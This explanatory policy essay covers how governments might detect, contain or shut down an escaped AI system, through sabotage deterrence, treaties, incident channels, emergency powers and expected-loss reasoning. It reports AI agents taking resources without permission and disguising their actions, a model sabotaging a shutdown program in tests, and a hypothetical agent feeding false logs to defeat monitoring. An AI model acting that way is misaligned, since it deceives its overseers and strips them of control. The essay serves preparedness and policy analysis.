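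The threat is meant to stop governments from taking large risks of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

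### Would the threat work?

A rival has to know what a project is doing before deciding to sabotage it. Satellites can find a large data centre, but one used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. OpenAI needed nine days to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a foreign spy could easily miss something. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would expose most of them. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. An AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the code broke the rules, though they admit this idea is speculative.

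It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI research may pass from people to machines gradually, without any event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of copies of a system design their successors. But suppose software did 30% of a laboratory's research one year, 60% the next and 90% the year after. A rival that waited for 100% might be too late, while one that attacked at 60% might be attacking over something its own companies also did. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify the steps of escalation in advance and to distinguish destabilising projects from everyday services. They don't give a measurable threshold, and they call defining one a "wicked" problem that needs continual adjustment.

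Sabotage could also start a war. If a power plant fails, the country's government may not know whether the attackers wanted to stop an AI project or were preparing an invasion. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and relying on cyberattacks, which would make missile strikes less likely. These precautions would limit the damage from an attack whose purpose is clear, but they would help less with a covert attack, because the victim has to guess who was responsible and why.

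The political scientist James Fearon, whose model of war Goldstein applied to AI, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI is unlikely to let one country reliably destroy another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. A state that lost the race could therefore still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to risk war over a rival's data centre. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly feared that its nuclear weapons were about to become useless. Fearon's argument also gives states no reason to fear an accident less, since nuclear weapons can't deter an AI system that has no territory.

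Covert sabotage, one of the proposed methods, could help cause an escape. The example in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes stealing a model's weights, which would create another copy outside the developer's control.

### After the escape

Deterrence works by changing a government's decision, so it has little effect once a system has escaped. Bombing the developer's data centre would leave copies running elsewhere, some possibly in the attacker's own country, and might destroy evidence that investigators need. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that there may be no way to regain control if one powerful system gets loose.

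The threat of attack could make the first hours after an escape worse. A government that expects rivals to respond to an escape by attacking its AI industry has a reason to hide it, just when other countries need to start looking for copies of the system. States that adopt this kind of deterrence would need to credibly promise not to punish a government that promptly reports an escape.

Threats might still work on a government that shelters the system. In the example above, B gains only 1 unit by refusing to contain it, so B would change its choice if it expected to lose more than that from sanctions. Sanctions are a better first step than sabotage here, because A needs B's engineers to help find the copies.

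### An agreement to stop

Governments could instead agree not to build the most dangerous systems. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used in 2023. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building.

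At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the training limit, so smaller groups are unlikely to exceed it. But after an escape, smaller groups matter more, because 14 chips are enough to run a trillion-parameter model. A treaty that prevented dangerous training could therefore still miss a single copy of an escaped model.

Inspectors would mainly check the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several suitable methods, though mostly to keep chips away from terrorists. Sellers would need licences that record who receives each chip. Inspectors would compare those records with the chips in each building, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Satellite images would help find undeclared data centres. Officials would also check that owners had disposed of chips they called obsolete, rather than quietly reselling them.

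A fixed limit would weaken as methods improved, like the dollar threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, so the draft treaty also bans some research, including work that would make training much more efficient. A few people can do such research with a whiteboard, which makes it far harder to monitor than a building full of chips. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

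Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a strong objection to a promise without inspections, but the draft treaty relies on inspections. The two camps overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections, and some supporters of a treaty would enforce it with military strikes.

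Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to see economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This could make an arms agreement easier to check, but it would help less with loss of control, because an escaped civilian model could be just as dangerous as a military one.

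Politics is currently a bigger obstacle. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI risks alongside trade. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led an exchange in September. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

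InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the United States and China had not publicly settled which events would justify a warning or what information it should contain. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

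The analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning of an escape, since a system may break into many computers before it hurts anyone. But it could also produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them carefully.

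Triolo adds that each government first needs a rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the American government could not have warned China until OpenAI worked out what had happened, nine days after the attack began. By then, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers and blamed the American government.

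The talks have continued. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. If both armed forces honoured the understanding, neither would let software start a war in response to an escaped AI system, though it wouldn't restrain the escaped system itself.

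Rivalry limits what the two governments can tell each other through the channel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's government objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). A useful warning might also reveal how a company's best model works. Governments could reduce this problem by sending a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would let cloud companies search for exact copies without receiving the model. The fingerprint would not match an altered copy.

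A line of communication is also useless if one side won't answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens.

### Who would tell everyone else?

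A channel between two governments excludes all other countries. The United Nations has its scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, but neither can order a country to shut down a data centre. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

A network of AI safety institutes launched in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Japan, the European Union and the United States. The institutes have tested models together, so their engineers know one another and could compare evidence quickly in an emergency. But China is not a member, and the network cannot require companies or governments to report anything.

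Australia's dispute with OpenAI shows that governments can lack a reliable way to learn about incidents involving foreign companies' AI systems. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about an agent's intrusion into a government health portal. Because OpenAI is an American company, Australian officials had little control over its monitoring, and no treaty required the American government to find out about the intrusion and tell them. A delay that long would be disastrous if an agent had left copies of itself behind.

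### The rule after Chernobyl

Nuclear accidents once had the same gap. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two and a half days. By then, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, over 1,000 kilometres away, had already detected the radiation.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force the next month. A country must notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for their safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then pass on information that helps others limit the harm. It can contact the affected countries directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and every country in the convention must keep a contact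 point available at all hours.

Under a companion treaty on assistance, a country can ask for foreign experts and equipment but normally stays in charge of the work on its own territory. A similar rule for AI would let foreign engineers help remove copies of a system without breaching the country's sovereignty.

An AI version would need an earlier trigger. A reactor's operators usually know when they have had an accident, whereas a developer may need days to establish whether a copy has escaped. The duty to notify should therefore begin when a company has good reason to suspect an escape. Governments would also have to accept some false alarms and agree not to treat them as admissions of guilt.

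The nuclear convention has no penalties, and it relies on the country where an accident happens to admit it. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source. Russia's neighbours could detect the cloud without its help, but to detect an escaped AI system, other states would have to rely on cloud companies and the owners of hacked computers, who may not recognise what they have found.

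## How would a government choose in the first days?

A government would probably have to act before it knew whether an escaped AI system, a foreign state or a criminal gang was attacking it. It would do best to start with reversible measures that make sense whatever the cause, such as isolating suspect data centres. Whether it should go further depends on how likely the danger is and on how much more harm a drastic measure would prevent than a mild one.

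### An exercise with 26 dead

In 2025 RAND ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with different players. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

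Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players wanted to identify the attacker first.

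A wrong guess could be worse than no guess, because it might turn an essential partner into an enemy while the system kept spreading. But the right answer may come slowly, as it did even for OpenAI in July, and a government might have only the traces on victims' computers. These could mislead, because an agent using a stolen password looks like the password's owner, and a foreign spy agency could be running a stolen copy of an American model. The players also wanted to know whether an attack by AI agents was an accident or whether somebody had ordered it.

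They identified three things worth doing whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyber-defences of critical infrastructure and military communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The players lacked much of what they needed for anything more ambitious. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut down only those, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They wanted manual backups, a private channel to China, and a means of communication that the agents could not have compromised. They wanted to counterattack but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. They had no estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy. Most of the people who could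 have analysed the agents worked for private companies.

In two of the runs, the players disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercises show what officials might ask for in a crisis, but not which measures would work. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players faced no real consequences for bad decisions. The organisers chose to emphasise loss of control, so the results cannot be used to estimate how likely such an attack is. The organisers also told the players who the attacker was after a week, but a real attacker might avoid being identified. RAND plans to run the scenario again and may give players a way to identify the attacker quickly. That would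 help show whether better attribution improves players' decisions or only makes them more confident.

### Which signs should raise the alarm?

Officials need to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. RAND's 2025 framework divides the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment. It reports that there were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response and that AI companies' safety policies did not agree on when to escalate. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, had already asked the American government to set such thresholds, hold regular drills and create an AI emergency unit.

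Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven warning signs:

- *scheming*, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey;
- deceiving people;
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- *goal misgeneralization*, or learning the wrong goal from training;
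- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

A simple video game shows how a system can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained a program on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins.

These signs help place a case on the Institute for Security and Technology's severity scale. The scale runs from level 0, where none have been seen, to level 5, where controls have failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. For example, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 early trials by Palisade Research. The criteria for level 4 include three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position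 on the current level.

The July attack would be hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1. But they took resources without permission, disguised some of their actions and harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. Yet OpenAI regained control by ordinary means, which should keep the attack below level 4. The scale dates from February, before anyone had to classify an attack like this. Officials could improve it by separately scoring how badly a system is behaving and how hard it would be to stop. The second score is more useful for deciding whether to shut down a network.

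China has gone further than most countries in adding AI to its general emergency plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Chinese law divides an emergency into the four phases of prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

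But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because its AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of ability. These measures would make emergencies less likely, but during one, an official would still have to work out which data centre to close.

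### Who gives the order?

It is often unclear who may order a shutdown. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave open who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency under a 1976 law. The declaration gives the president access to specific powers in other laws, not a general power to shut things down. One of the most commonly used of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it is poorly suited to an American company's agents running on American machines.

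State governors can also declare emergencies. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many state laws then let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote many of these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. A governor might be able to use such a law to close a local data centre, but not to shut down copies of the AI system in other states.

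Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder:

| Step | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using it | The system hides what it is doing |
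| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has passwords nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut grid power | Electricity company, grid operator or government | The building has backup power |

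Private companies control the first four steps. If they refuse, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the most realistic route, but it would take time. Cutting grid power is a weak fallback, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

In one scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't stop the agent because it controls neither the adapted model nor the machines. Even if officials knew which building the agent was in, they would still need someone with the authority to close the building. The AI Kill Switch Act might not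 help, because a firm of that size could fall below the Act's revenue threshold.

*The Little Amber Book*, published by the UK government, explains that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations for the most serious emergencies. The government does not need to formally declare an emergency first. The monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. According to the Cabinet Office's *The Amber Book*, the department leading the response checks that existing powers are not enough, then drafts the regulations. The Cabinet Office coordinates the other departments through COBR, the government's crisis meetings.

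It may not be obvious which department should lead. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science and technology department, answered a parliamentary question about how departments were preparing for a loss of control. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute. The science and technology department no longer exists, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the department for digital, culture, media and sport has taken over its cyber-security bill. If nobody is sure who should lead, the responsibility falls to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*.

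Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argues that ministers have no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown, and proposed adding one to the bill. The government rejected the idea in September. It replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reported. This is a good reply if the dangerous copies are abroad, but not if they are in a British data centre. Ministers could try to write emergency regulations during the crisis, but data-centre staff would not have practised carrying them out.

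Computer Weekly describes a proposal that would require British data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have to give operators as much notice of a shutdown order as possible, and operators could challenge the order in the High Court. These safeguards would protect lawful businesses, but notice could warn the AI system if it was reading an operator's email. In October the government tabled its own amendment, which would help it investigate how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

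### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose officials think that a system will do 1,000 units of harm with probability *p* if nobody stops it. They can isolate suspect data centres, which costs 1 unit and prevents 60% of the harm, or order a wide shutdown of networks and power, which costs 50 units and prevents 80%. These numbers are invented, and a real government would struggle to estimate any of them. The expected loss is the cost of the measure plus the harm that it fails to prevent:

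- isolation: 1 + 400*p*
- wide shutdown: 50 + 200*p*

| Chance of harm | Do nothing | Isolate | Shut down widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 41 | 70 |
| 50% | 500 | 201 | 150 |

The shutdown itself does 49 units more harm than isolation but prevents an extra 200*p* units of harm from the AI, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.245. Isolation does so little harm that it is better than doing nothing even if the chance of harm from the AI is only 0.2%.

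The threshold depends heavily on how well the shutdown works. If the shutdown prevents 65% of the harm instead of 80%, it is better than isolation only if *p* is above 0.98, so officials would have to be almost certain of disaster. If both measures prevent 10% of the harm, the shutdown is never better, because it costs 49 units more for the same benefit.

If an expert is right that nobody can stop the system, desperate measures will fail too. The expert's view therefore weakens the case for those measures, even though it may sound like an argument for them. It also makes prevention more valuable. Cutting the chance of harm from 30% to 20% is worth 40 units if isolation prevents 60% of the harm, and 90 units if it prevents only 10%. It may be too late to prevent this escape, but the government can still order other developers to close the same security hole.

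Accommodation also becomes more attractive. If the chance of harm is 30% and isolation prevents only 10% of the harm, the expected loss is 271. If spending 30 units on backups for hospitals and power companies would halve the harm, the expected loss would fall to 166.

However, the expert may mean only that mild measures will fail. If isolation prevents 10% of the harm but a shutdown still prevents 80%, the threshold for a shutdown falls to 0.07. So officials need to know whether the expert thinks control is impossible or just too expensive, because an emergency may justify the expense.

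### What if the alarm is false?

Most alarms about rare dangers are false. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 suspicious events are real escapes, and a monitor raises the alarm for 95% of the real ones and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 events, it would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 50, so an alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. If a real escape would do the full 1,000 units of harm, a 9% chance is more than enough to justify isolation but not enough to justify a wide shutdown.

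A second alarm from an equally accurate and fully independent monitor would raise the chance to about 64%, which would justify the shutdown. But two monitors that rely on the same logs are not independent. An agent that falsifies those logs, like the one in Colgan's example, could fool both, and a single software fault could trigger false alarms in both.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a governor should not be able to claim emergency powers based on a laboratory's warning unless someone independent has examined it. This rule is sensible for drastic measures but could be too strict for isolation, because the developer may be the only one with any evidence in the first hours. A government could require little evidence for brief, reversible measures and strong evidence for anything that would cause lasting damage.

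Emergency powers also need an end date. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, Pennsylvania's voters limited their governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. A similar limit would give officials time to isolate machines and investigate. A longer campaign to remove copies of the AI system would need the legislature's approval to continue, so officials would have to show that it was still necessary.

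### Is it worth waiting a day?

Investigators may learn a lot in a day, but a spreading system becomes harder to stop. If the chance of harm is 30%, then with the original figures a wide shutdown today has an expected loss of 110, compared with 121 for isolation alone.

Now suppose officials isolate the suspect data centres today, and investigators will know by tomorrow whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the government has lost only 1 unit, and if it is, the government orders the shutdown a day late. If the late shutdown still prevents 75% of the harm, the expected loss is 91, so waiting is better than ordering the shutdown today. If it prevents only 65%, the expected loss is 121 and waiting is worse. The two choices have the same expected loss when the late shutdown prevents about 69% of the harm.

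Isolation is useful here partly because officials can reverse it. They can reconnect a data centre if they were wrong to isolate it, or order a wider shutdown if they were right, but they can't undo a nuclear explosion. Disconnecting a machine also preserves evidence that deleting its copy of the system would destroy.

Waiting is much riskier if investigators are unlikely to learn anything. The players in the RAND exercises received an answer after a week, but a hidden system could leave officials as uncertain as on the first day. A leader should therefore ask what evidence the investigators expect to have within a day before agreeing to wait.

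### The harm that an average hides

A system with an average harm of 1,000 units could do 1,000 units every time, or it could do 100 units 99% of the time and 90,100 units the other 1%. The second system would usually do less harm than the first, but most of its expected harm comes from the rare disaster.

Suppose isolation prevents 60% of the harm in the ordinary case and none in the disaster, while a wide shutdown prevents 80% in the ordinary case and half in the disaster. The shutdown is then better if the chance of harm is above about 0.10, compared with 0.245 before. People who worry about extinction therefore have a serious argument for drastic action, because a measure that looks excessive for the ordinary case could be worth taking because of the disaster.

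The argument fails if a shutdown would also prevent none of the disaster in the worst case, because it would then never be better than isolation in this example. Experts have the most reason to doubt that anything would work in the worst case, since it involves the most capable and widespread system.

Drastic measures can also cause rare disasters. If a nuclear pulse had a 1% chance of starting a war that did 100,000 units of harm, the risk of war alone would add 1,000 units to the pulse's expected harm, as much as the average harm it was supposed to prevent.

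A government might try to avoid the worst possible outcome instead of comparing the average outcomes of its options. But it may not be able to choose by this rule alone, because both action and inaction could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Officials would still have to judge which catastrophe was more likely, probably with little evidence for either.

### Comparing the three responses

| | Containment | Confrontation | Accommodation |
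|---|---|---|---|
| A possible first step | Isolate suspect machines and cancel stolen passwords | Cut power across a region or attack infrastructure | Switch essential services to backups and manual controls |
| Who has to act | Developers, cloud companies and network operators | Heads of government, armed forces and power companies | Hospitals, power companies, banks and regulators |
| What officials most need to know | Where the copies are | Whether drastic action would stop a system that milder measures can't | What the system could damage |
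| Harm to bystanders | Small at first, larger as more networks close | Enormous and nearly certain | Small from the response, but the system can keep doing harm |
| Can the government reverse it? | Usually, if it acts early | Often not | Backups yes, but not knowledge given to the system |
| How it usually fails | Somebody misses a copy | Copies survive and people are weaker | The system grows stronger, or people come to depend on it |
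| If experts doubt that anyone can remove the system | Can still buy time | Harder to justify, unless the doubt is only about milder measures | Easier to justify, if people can survive the harm |

A government can begin containment and accommodation on the same day, by isolating suspect machines while hospitals switch to their backups. Confrontation could undermine both, so it should need separate approval, under conditions that officials set down before the crisis. These could include two independent confirmations of the danger, evidence that isolation is failing, and a credible estimate of how much more harm confrontation would prevent.

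Other countries need to know these conditions too, especially if their own networks would suffer. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements and private diplomatic channels, so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch. One such agreement could commit each country to isolate suspect data centres for 48 hours at another's request, even if neither could yet prove who was responsible.
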